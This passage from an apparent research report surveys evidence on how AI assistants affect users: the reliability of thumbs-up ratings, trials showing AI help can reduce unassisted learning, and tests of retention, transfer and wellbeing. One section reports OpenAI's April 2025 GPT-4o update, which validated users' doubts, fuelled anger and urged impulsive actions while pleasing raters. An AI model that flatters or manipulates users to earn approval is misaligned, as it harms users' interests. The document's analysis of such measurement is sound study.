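1² / (1² + 2²) = 20%.

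Replies rated one point higher will on average be 0.2 points more helpful and 0.8 points more pleasant. The user still gains, though only a fifth as much as the ratings suggest. The gain disappears only if pleasantness itself reduces the benefit. If each point of pleasantness takes away 0.25 points of benefit, the total is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0, and if it takes away more, the user loses as ratings rise. The argument against ratings therefore requires both that they are noisy or partly superficial and that whatever pleases users does some harm or displaces something useful, as a worked answer might displace Ines's own attempt at the problem.

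The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a product that seems to have pleased users without benefiting them. OpenAI writes that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the launch, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the training, since both relied on users' immediate reactions.

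OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift came from the ratings. OpenAI said in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B test results look good.

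Sharma and colleagues tested the link between training and harm more directly and found a milder result. They used AI to produce 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model (another name for a reward model) then picked the reply it scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates. If it favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as the number of candidates grew. The share it picked barely rose or fell. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so developers can apparently keep much of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of the reward. But the preference model also did little to discourage disempowering replies, and the prompts were artificial. Training on ratings can reinforce what pleases users at their expense,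 but how much depends on what else goes into the reward.

### Where users can check the result

Ratings are more trustworthy when users can see whether the help worked, as they usually can after finishing a recipe. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. It asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and got one in 16.7% of about 30,000 conversations. The average rating was 3.05 among users who never started a task, 3.84 among those who started one, and 4.17 among those who finished.

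The ratings were still noisy. They clustered at 1 and 5, and no feature of the conversation correlated with them more strongly than 0.26. Three annotators who read 100 of the transcripts agreed quite well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24). Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement with users to the annotators' stricter standards. The users' ratings could also be better informed, since none of the annotators had tasted the food.

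Negative ratings may be particularly informative. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said thumbs data was often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. If Ines marks down a reply because its code crashed, the company can believe her. Her thumbs up for an explanation is weaker evidence, because she can't tell whether she has understood it until she tries a problem alone. And even if the code she is given runs, she may still be unable to write any herself. Companies could reasonably use ratings to find broken answers, but look elsewhere for evidence that users have learned something or received good advice about a marriage.

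### Asking again two days later

If users rate conversations too early, one remedy is to ask them again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that does this. When a user's conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini falls under one of nine topics, such as homework or travel, a pop-up asks for ratings of qualities like trustworthiness and accuracy. BITE then watches the user's Gmail for a message that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about where to stay. When it finds a match, it shows the user the old exchange and asks them to rate it again.

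Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another raised his ratings of the AI's accuracy and relevance after spending more time with the research papers for a school project.

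This study usefully shows that people will revise their ratings, but it is very thin evidence about AI assistants in general. Most of the participants were students, and 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework. The 71 follow-ups came from the same eight people, so they are not independent. Trust was the only one of five rated qualities that changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). If the five were unrelated and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 23%. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but even that pattern was not significant.

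There was also no comparison group, so the ratings might have fallen simply because BITE collected them twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her. And a matching email does not prove that anyone acted on the advice.

Larger studies would still face the biases of rating advice in retrospect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight. Someone who takes a job on an assistant's sensible advice may rate that advice poorly if the firm unexpectedly goes bankrupt, and people may defend poor advice because they have already acted on it. Delayed ratings also miss problems that users never notice, such as a false belief or a gap in what a student learned. They may still be better than immediate ratings, and a later section covers attempts to train models on delayed or simulated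 hindsight. But for a skill like choosing a statistical test, researchers can give users a problem to solve without the assistant instead of relying on anyone's opinion of the help.

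## Performance with AI help and ability without it

An unassisted test is one that people take without the AI system they practised or worked with. Researchers need it because work done with an assistant reflects both the user's ability and the assistant's. Suppose Ines gets 90% of her homework questions right with the assistant and 55% of similar questions right without it. Most people do worse without a good tool, so the 35-point drop is not in itself a harm. Whether the assistant has helped or harmed her depends on what she would have scored on the same unassisted test after practising some other way, and researchers can't work that out from her homework marks.

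Companies can't tell from their usage logs how well users would perform without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it is much easier to see in such data when people apply skills they already have than when they form new ones. Controlled experiments can measure new skills, but only on a far smaller scale than that of everyday AI use.

### Why smooth practice can teach less

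Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that carries over to new situations. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or right after it. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment they review, students learned to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group practised one shape at a time, and the other practised the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group solved more a week later.

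A likely reason is that students who took one shape at a time never had to work out which formula a problem needed. An assistant can remove the same step. If Ines pastes in a data set and asks what to do, she practices running a statistical test but not choosing one. She also makes fewer mistakes, which may not be an advantage. Soderstrom and Bjork write that the conditions producing the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

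Difficulty helps students learn only up to a point. A student who is stuck on a problem for an hour may learn nothing from it, when one hint would have let her do the rest herself. The choice between giving and withholding help has no general solution. The education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven call it the assistance dilemma.

Learners can also upset the balance themselves. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who used an intelligent tutoring system for two lessons on scatterplots. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, and recorded what the pupil was doing. Some pupils were "gaming the system", which meant clicking through hints until the answer appeared, or entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepted one. Pupils spent only 3% of their time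 gaming and 11% chatting about other things, yet gaming had the stronger negative correlation with scores on the test afterwards (−0.38, against −0.19 for chatting, which could be chance).

Pupils who knew less to begin with gamed more, which might explain the gamers' low scores. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the 8 heaviest gamers with 24 pupils who never gamed but had done equally badly on a test beforehand. The gamers averaged 44% afterwards and the others 68%. With only 8 gamers, the difference isn't conclusive (p = 0.10), and pupils who choose to game may differ in other ways. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40% of students game tutoring systems at least sometimes, and *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites research linking gaming to lower state test results and college enrolment. A student using a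 chat assistant can ask for the answer without clicking through hints.

### The Turkish high-school trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when students have that option. They randomly assigned 50 classrooms, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey, to three groups. One group practised maths with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The comparison group had textbooks and notes.

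The trial's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each grade, according to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with the resources given to their group, and then everyone took an exam without AI.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the comparison group, which never had AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exams, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the comparison group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. These percentages are relative, so if the comparison group averaged 60 points on an exam, a 17% loss would put the GPT Base group at about 50.

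Students using GPT Tutor got more than double the practice grades of students with textbooks, and those using GPT Base also got higher grades than the textbook group. On the exams, neither AI group did better than the textbook group, so the higher practice grades did not mean that students had learned more maths. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", trying to get answers from it during practice and then doing worse alone. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented that.

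Students took each exam at the end of the session in which they had practised, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it measured performance and could not show whether the gap would last. The comparison group might have forgotten its extra knowledge within a month, or the GPT Base students might have fallen further behind when a later topic built on the earlier one. Finding out would require a delayed test, which the next section covers. Four sessions also gave students little time to learn to use the chat well. Because students in one classroom share a teacher and influence each other, assigning 50 classrooms provides less information than assigning 1,000 students individually.

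### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job have a reason to take shortcuts, since their employer usually wants the task finished. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial with 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took, without AI, a 27-point quiz on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

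People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although both the paper and Anthropic's summary give 17%. The effect size is 0.74 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The assistant probably reduced what people learned, but the trial had too few people to show precisely by how much.

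The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by fixing errors on their own. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score.

The questions people asked seem to have mattered more. Twelve participants asked only about concepts or asked for explanations along with the code. They averaged about 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. Another twelve left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant and averaged about 33%. The first approach may well protect learning, but participants chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions might have done well on the quiz anyway.

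These programmers judged their own learning more accurately than the physics students in the previous section. The group without AI reported learning more, and some people who used the assistant said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

### Giving up sooner

A low score on an unassisted test can mean that someone lacks the skill or has stopped trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem's solution in advance, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and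 gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
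| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, but participants with GPT-5 could pass that check without knowing any fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment gives a more reliable estimate for fractions because the team screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (from 0.45 to 0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

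In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked it for hints or clarification, even though the two groups had started with similar scores. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may not be entirely due to how they used it.

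The effect appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and nobody knows whether it would still be there the next day. Participants also got the same pay however many problems they solved, and someone who skips a fraction problem under those terms might try much harder on her own coursework. Cheating is another problem for online studies. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their trial on one crowdworking platform, 25 to 35% of people in the group without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help.

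### Eleven quarters of maths problems

The three trials measured the effects of minutes or hours with AI. ALEKS, a maths platform that millions of students use, has records covering much longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares students' work on two kinds of ALEKS problem, because the records don't show who used AI. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but for a graph problem they have to read a plot and move its parts on the screen. A cause unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic or a new curriculum, should have changed their work on both kinds in much the same way.

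In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and fifth graders showed no detectable change. On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised, which suggests that greater efficiency alone doesn't explain the shorter study time.

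The platform sometimes adds randomly chosen questions to that placement test. The odds of getting a word problem right, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% among students who took the test under supervision and rose by 85% among unsupervised students. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower their score to 53%, and an 85% rise would increase it to 74%. A college that relied on the unsupervised test would conclude that its students were getting better at word problems.

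The 25% figure rests on 6,698 answers and has a wide confidence interval, from a 2% to a 44% reduction in the odds. The records of study time and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a student who copied answers later got questions wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, the opposite trends in supervised and unsupervised tests are hard to explain without AI use, and they suggest that the losses in the trials were not due only to the artificial conditions of the experiments.

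### Studies that found no loss

Other experiments have found that AI help left people's own ability intact or improved it. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes a trial in which beginners learned to program with or without Codex, an early code-writing model. The group with Codex wrote correct code 1.8 times as often as the group without it. On later tests without Codex, the two groups did equally well, and after a week the group that had used it did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant. This may be because the beginners had to modify programs by hand after each writing task, so they always did some of the coding themselves.

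*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people. Those who got help written by ChatGPT while practising maths improved by 17%, and those without help improved by 1.85%. The software decided how to present the help, so students could not simply have ChatGPT solve the problem for them.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching when they studied a new topic, and enjoyed it more. In the researchers' model, students who use AI as a tutor gain knowledge, while those who have it write their essays lose what the writing would have taught them. The researchers caution against expecting AI to raise learning overall, because students outside an experiment may spend the time it saves on something else.

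The effect may also depend on who is using the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Among ordinary users, skill grew more slowly in those whose practice records showed a pattern that the study associates with AI use. This was not the case among users who had made it onto teams for elite contests. Two programmers can therefore submit equally good AI-assisted solutions but differ in what they could do alone, and AI-free contests help distinguish them.

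### If the assistant is always available

A user could accept all these results and still see no problem. Few adults regret being slow at long division, because they always have a calculator. Similarly, if Ines will have an assistant for the rest of her career, her score without it might matter little.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the user will have the assistant whenever she needs the skill, her results with it will be just as good whether or not she could do the task alone, and she doesn't need the skill to learn anything else. All three seem to hold for an engineering student who has an assistant write his compulsory history essay. He will rarely need to write another, a mistake in it would do little damage, and he doesn't need essay writing to learn bridge design. Given his plans, an unassisted writing test would measure an ability he has no use for.

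The assumption about equally good results fails when users have to catch the AI's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues make this point about workers in general, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding bugs. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of statistical analyses right. A nurse who understands statistics catches 70% of its errors, and one who doesn't catches 20%. Out of 1,000 analyses, 50 are wrong, and the first nurse misses 15 of them while the second misses 40. If the assistant's accuracy improves to 99.5%, they miss 1.5 and 4. Understanding statistics then makes much less difference, unless a single wrong analysis could harm a patient. The objection therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more accurate, at least for routine work.

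Ines may also be unable to use the assistant when she needs it. A hospital may block chatbots on its computers, a subscription may become too expensive, or a doctor on a ward round may ask her a question and expect an immediate answer. An exam that bans AI is a poor example, because the university could change that rule. If she lacks the assistant on 2% of the occasions when she needs statistics, a 10-point loss in her unaided ability lowers her average result by only 0.2 points. The time she saves on the other 98% could easily be worth more, but the average is a poor guide if the 2% includes emergencies.

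Later learning is the strongest reason to care whether people can use a skill without AI, because an assistant can supply an answer but not the understanding that the next lesson requires. Liu and colleagues note that fractions look easy to delegate, yet students who haven't mastered them will struggle with algebra. The same applies to Ines if she takes a regression course in the spring. Better AI doesn't solve this problem and may worsen it by making delegation more tempting. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the AI already had every answer, and people still did worse afterwards.

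Rismanchian and colleagues say calculators have not had this effect because a student who uses one still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can make those decisions too. The distinction is useful, but they present no data of their own on calculators, and a student can use a chatbot for arithmetic alone.

### Choosing between a test with AI and a test without it

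An unassisted test is the right main outcome when people will have to act alone, judge the AI's work or build on what they have learned. Ines will have to do all three. For the insurance worker who writes reports with an assistant every day, a better outcome might be the quality of those reports, including whether she notices errors that researchers have planted. Delegating can lower the quality of someone's work even when she keeps the tool. FutureEd describes a 2026 draft study in which teachers handed tasks to AI and their students scored lower on final exams.

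A trial could test the objection by randomly assigning people to practise with or without AI, then randomly assigning half of each group to take the final test with AI and half without. If, among those tested with AI, the people who practised without it do better, the skill they gained is useful even with AI. If they do no better, the objection holds for that task. Bastani and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Liu and colleagues tested people only without AI, so their results show that ability fell but not whether the loss matters to someone who keeps using AI.

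The ALEKS results show why someone should supervise any test, and the first fractions experiment shows why any screening should come before people get the AI. Asking users whether their skills have changed, as surveys of Claude users do, is easier but cannot replace a test. The test need not be a written exam. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests having students explain a program aloud, trace what it does line by line, find a defect, or modify it later, after the requirements have changed. Ines's examiner could give her a finished analysis that uses the wrong statistical test and ask her to find the mistake and explain how to fix it.

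## Whether a gain lasts and carries over to new tasks

Suppose Ines's examiner gives her the faulty analysis on the last day of term in December and she finds the mistake. She will need the same skill on her hospital placement in May, when the data will come from other patients and nobody will warn her that something is wrong. Her success in December is a good sign for May only if her knowledge lasts and she can use it outside the course. Retention is how much of a gain remains after a stated delay. Transfer is how far a gain carries over to tasks or settings that the person did not practise.

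### Choosing the date of the test

A delayed test is an unassisted test that people take days, weeks or months after they stop practising. For example, students who learn statistics by method A might average 80 points on the last day of practice and 50 points eight weeks later, while those who learn by method B average 70 and then 60. If both averages fall at a steady rate, they cross after four weeks, so a team that tests after two weeks would recommend A and a team that tests after six would recommend B, even though both report their results correctly. The delay should therefore match how long people will go before they need the skill, and researchers should fix it in the preregistration.

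Which of two study methods works better can depend on when students are tested. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students study short prose passages and then either reread them or try to recall them, which psychologists call retrieval practice. Students who reread the passages remembered more after five minutes, but those who practised recall remembered more after two days and after a week. Rereading also made students more confident that they would remember.

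When Ines reads an assistant's explanation of when to use a chi-squared test, she is doing something close to rereading. If the assistant asked her to explain the test from memory instead, she might do worse that evening but better in May.

Testing also complicates the measurement, because taking a test is a form of retrieval practice. If researchers test everyone in December and again in May, the December test will help people remember and raise their May scores above those of ordinary users. The researchers can check for this by randomly choosing half of each group to take only the May test. They also have to decide whether to announce the May test. Students who know about it may revise and hide a difference between the groups, although Ines might revise on a real placement too.

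### Students tested weeks after using AI

The trial of beginners with Codex, described in the previous section, tested them again after a week and found no significant difference. André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic in artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, according to ScienceAlert. We can't tell from these averages whether the ChatGPT group learned less in the first place or learned as much and forgot more. A developer would need to know which it was to fix the problem, although the result is the same for a user who needs the knowledge after six weeks.

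*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found the opposite over a shorter delay. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. About a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated the essays they then wrote without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher.

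The share of the gain that lasted depends on the units. In percentage points, the gain fell from 7.2 to 3.9, so 54% of it lasted. In standard deviations (SD), it fell from 0.28 to 0.21, so 75% lasted. The figures differ because scores on the later test were less spread out, which makes each point worth more in SD. The later gain could also be due to chance, unless adjusting for what students already knew makes the estimate much more precise. A simple comparison of two groups of this size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 SD on either side of the estimate, which is wide enough to include zero.

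Barcaui's delay was about six times as long, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the way students worked may explain more. In the 35-minute trial, students with and without AI worked in a supervised room under the same time limit, so those with AI could not hand the essay to ChatGPT and leave early. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the comparison group's. Students who had used AI to explain the topic were still ahead on the test. This fits the pattern in the previous section, but only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, delegated the writing, and they had chosen to work that way.

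Whether a gain lasts may also depend on the user's experience. The same paper cites research by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better able to see why a draft is good and copy the idea.

Another trial, reported by Akgun and Toker (2026) in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, compared three ways of practising with AI. It followed 89 students learning multiple regression in an applied statistics course. All of them tried some questions with an AI agent before the lesson, then had three practice sessions with it over the next seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of practice. One group answered questions that the agent adapted to their earlier answers, another answered a fixed series of questions without feedback,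 and the third asked the agent whatever they liked.

On the final test, students given adapted questions in their sessions averaged 78, those given fixed questions averaged 75, and those who directed their own sessions averaged 67. Only the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest averages (0.92 SD) was statistically significant, so the trial does not show that adapted questions worked better than fixed ones. Lower effort may explain why students who directed their own sessions did worse. Sessions were about equally long in all three groups, but raters saw much less sign of real effort in these students' conversation logs.

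The size of the effect is uncertain. The test had 14 multiple-choice questions, so 11 points is about one and a half questions. Scores on a parallel version of the test seven weeks earlier barely predicted the final scores, which suggests that the tests measured individual students poorly. Akgun and Toker also left out students who did not follow the procedures, which could have unbalanced the groups. The result could help Ines decide how to practise with an assistant, but it could not help her university decide whether to provide one, because everyone in the trial used AI.

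Developers could collect some delayed results more easily inside their own products. In the ALEKS placement test, about one item in 30 is an extra question that checks what students have retained. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that the platform assigns these questions independently of its estimate of what the student has mastered. If it tested only topics that students seemed to know well, it would overstate how much they remember. A general assistant could occasionally ask a willing user to solve a problem from the previous month again, though without supervision some people would look up the answer.

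### How an advantage disappears

Education researchers speak of fade-out when the effect of a programme shrinks after the programme ends. As a formula,

share of the benefit that lasts = benefit at the later date / benefit at the end of practice.

Each benefit is a difference between two groups, so a change in either group can shrink it. Suppose that in June pupils with tutoring software average 70 points and the comparison group averages 60. If the software group falls to 62 a year later and the comparison group stays at 60, the benefit has dropped from 10 points to 2 because pupils forgot. But if teachers covered the same material with everyone during the year, the averages might instead be 76 and 74. The benefit would again be 2 points, but because the comparison group caught up, not because pupils forgot.

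A study that reports only the difference between the groups doesn't show whether a gain faded because pupils forgot what they had learned or because their classmates caught up. Pupils who forget get little lasting benefit from their practice, whereas those whose classmates catch up had a head start for most of a year and may have used it. They can also lose the benefit of that head start if their next teacher spends the autumn repeating what they already know. Some gains may appear to fade only because the early test measured skills specific to the software and the later one did not.

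Workers who start using AI assistants late may often catch up with early users. Someone without an assistant this year may get a better one next year and could close the gap within weeks. Whether the early user gained anything of value then depends on what they did while ahead.

Results from tutoring software are consistent with fade-out but don't measure it directly. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 experiments on 11 systems in US schools. The average effect was 0.46 SD on tests straight after the programme and 0.16 SD on tests at the end of the school year. Most of that comparison is between different studies, which had different pupils and software. The comparison is somewhat fairer within ITSS, a reading programme that supplied half of all the results, where the effect was 0.75 SD on immediate tests and 0.34 SD at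 the end of the year. But some programmes run for most of the year, so an end-of-year test may come soon after they finish, and the immediate and end-of-year tests may also differ.

### Wellbeing three weeks after asking for advice

Delay matters for feelings as well as for knowledge. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025 the team had 2,302 adults in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, with instructions to the AI that varied between groups, and a ninth discussed hobbies and interests. Everyone filled in questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, covering topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and work. The researchers combined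 90 questions into a single wellbeing score.

About 95% of participants completed the follow-up. Just over 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions from the AI. People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake, as even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

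Straight after the conversation, the change in wellbeing was 0.09 points less favourable in the advice groups than in the hobby group on the combined score (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). This difference was small, since such scores usually have an SD of roughly 1. At the follow-up there was no clear difference (0.02 points, −0.07 to 0.04). The hobby chat had temporarily raised wellbeing, but by the follow-up both sets of participants were roughly back where they had started.

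On the day, wellbeing was slightly lower after talking about a personal problem than after talking about gardening. Three weeks later there was no sign of harm or benefit, so a company that measured wellbeing only on the day would have missed that the difference did not last.

The hobby group also shows why a comparison is needed to judge whether following advice helps. Among people who had sought advice, those who followed it improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't, and they were more likely to say that it had made them feel better. But people who acted on suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 points more than those who ignored them, so the 0.11-point difference doesn't show that the advice itself worked. Perhaps doing almost anything new is good for people, or those who were ready to make a change would have felt better anyway. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest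 that some participants may have reported both the action and the improvement because they thought the researchers expected it.

Giving the AI personal details about the user slightly increased both the share who followed its advice (from 73.6% to 77.7%) and wellbeing at the follow-up (by 0.05 points). People who got this personalised advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group.

The trial rules out more than a tiny advantage of advice over a hobby chat, at least for average wellbeing after one conversation. Every participant talked to the AI, so the trial can't show whether either is better than no conversation. It also provides little evidence about people who consult an assistant every night or in a crisis. In addition, a filter blocked harmful replies, a protection ordinary users would not have had.

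A score made from 90 questions is also hard to change with 20 minutes of advice. People's scores were very stable from one session to the next, with correlations of at least 0.89. Someone who finally sees a dentist on GPT-4o's advice has benefited, but his answers about his job and friends will probably stay the same.

### Near and far transfer

Researchers need to say how far they expect a benefit to spread. Near transfer means using what you learned on a task much like the one you practised, while far transfer means using it on a very different task or in very different circumstances. *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) made this distinction more exact by splitting it into several dimensions.

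Some of their dimensions describe what a person carries over, which can be a fixed procedure, such as the steps of a t-test, or a general principle, such as checking whether two groups were alike to begin with. The improvement can show in speed, accuracy or approach. Tasks also differ in how much the person has to remember. Ines may only have to carry out a test that the question names, or she may have to realize on her own that she needs a test and remember which one.

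Six further dimensions describe the context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the form of the task. A near test for Ines would be a multiple-choice question about another nursing data set, which she answers alone at her desk the next day for coursework. A far test would differ from her practice on nearly every dimension. For example, she might have to tell a doctor on a ward in May why a drug company's chart does not support its claim.

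A test can be near on one of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions and far on another, so a claim of "far transfer" is hard to interpret unless it names the dimension. Time is one of the dimensions, which makes retention a special case of transfer. To find out why Ines fails on the ward, researchers should change one dimension at a time. If she can still answer the coursework question in May, she hasn't forgotten the material, so her difficulty must come from the setting or from not noticing that statistics is relevant.

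Most of the AI trials described so far used near tests. Shen and Tamkin's programmers took a quiz on the library they had just used, and Liu and colleagues tested people on fraction problems after they had worked on other fraction problems. The exams in the Turkish trial covered the topics of that day's session. These trials therefore show that AI can reduce what people learn about a topic, but not whether it makes them better or worse at learning the next one.

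### Tests that resemble the lessons

The benefit tends to look larger when the test is closer to the practice material. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66 SD. The average effect was 0.73 SD on tests the evaluators had developed themselves, but only 0.13 SD on standardised tests. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.73 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 77th percentile, while 0.13 SD would move her to the 55th.

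Leite and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. The average effect in their review was 0.20 SD on standardised tests (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.23) and 0.48 SD on researchers' own tests. The second estimate rested on only 16 results and was not statistically significant (interval −0.15 to 1.12). The reviewers did not test whether the two averages differed, and their figures alone could not have established the earlier finding.

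Reviews disagree about whether tests written by researchers show larger effects than standardised tests. Leite and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which effects on reading comprehension were 0.73 SD larger on researchers' tests. In another review, from 2014, the averages for the two kinds of test were almost identical, at 0.41 and 0.42 SD, but it included studies without random assignment, which makes its averages harder to trust. The type of test probably matters, but the gap probably won't be as wide everywhere as Kulik and Fletcher found.

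Researchers' own tests can show a larger gain than a standardised exam even when both are accurate. Suppose the exam covers 40 topics and the software teaches four of them. If pupils gain 20 points on those four and nothing on the rest, a test of the four topics will show a gain of 20 points, and the exam will show a gain of 2. The larger figure is more useful to a school that wants help with exactly those topics, but it does not measure improvement in mathematics as a whole.

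The larger figure can be misleading even for the topics it covers. If the test copies the layout and wording of the software, part of the gain among pupils who used the software will come from knowing the format, which the comparison group hasn't practised. The same could happen in a trial of an AI assistant if the company that built it also wrote the final test, or used the assistant to write it. Having somebody outside the project write some of the questions is an easy precaution.

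### Success on the next maths topic

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a seven-week trial of an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The trial measured several outcomes, some closely tied to the tutor's help and others less so. LearnLM is a model that Google adjusted for teaching. The pupils worked through short, single-topic units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help.

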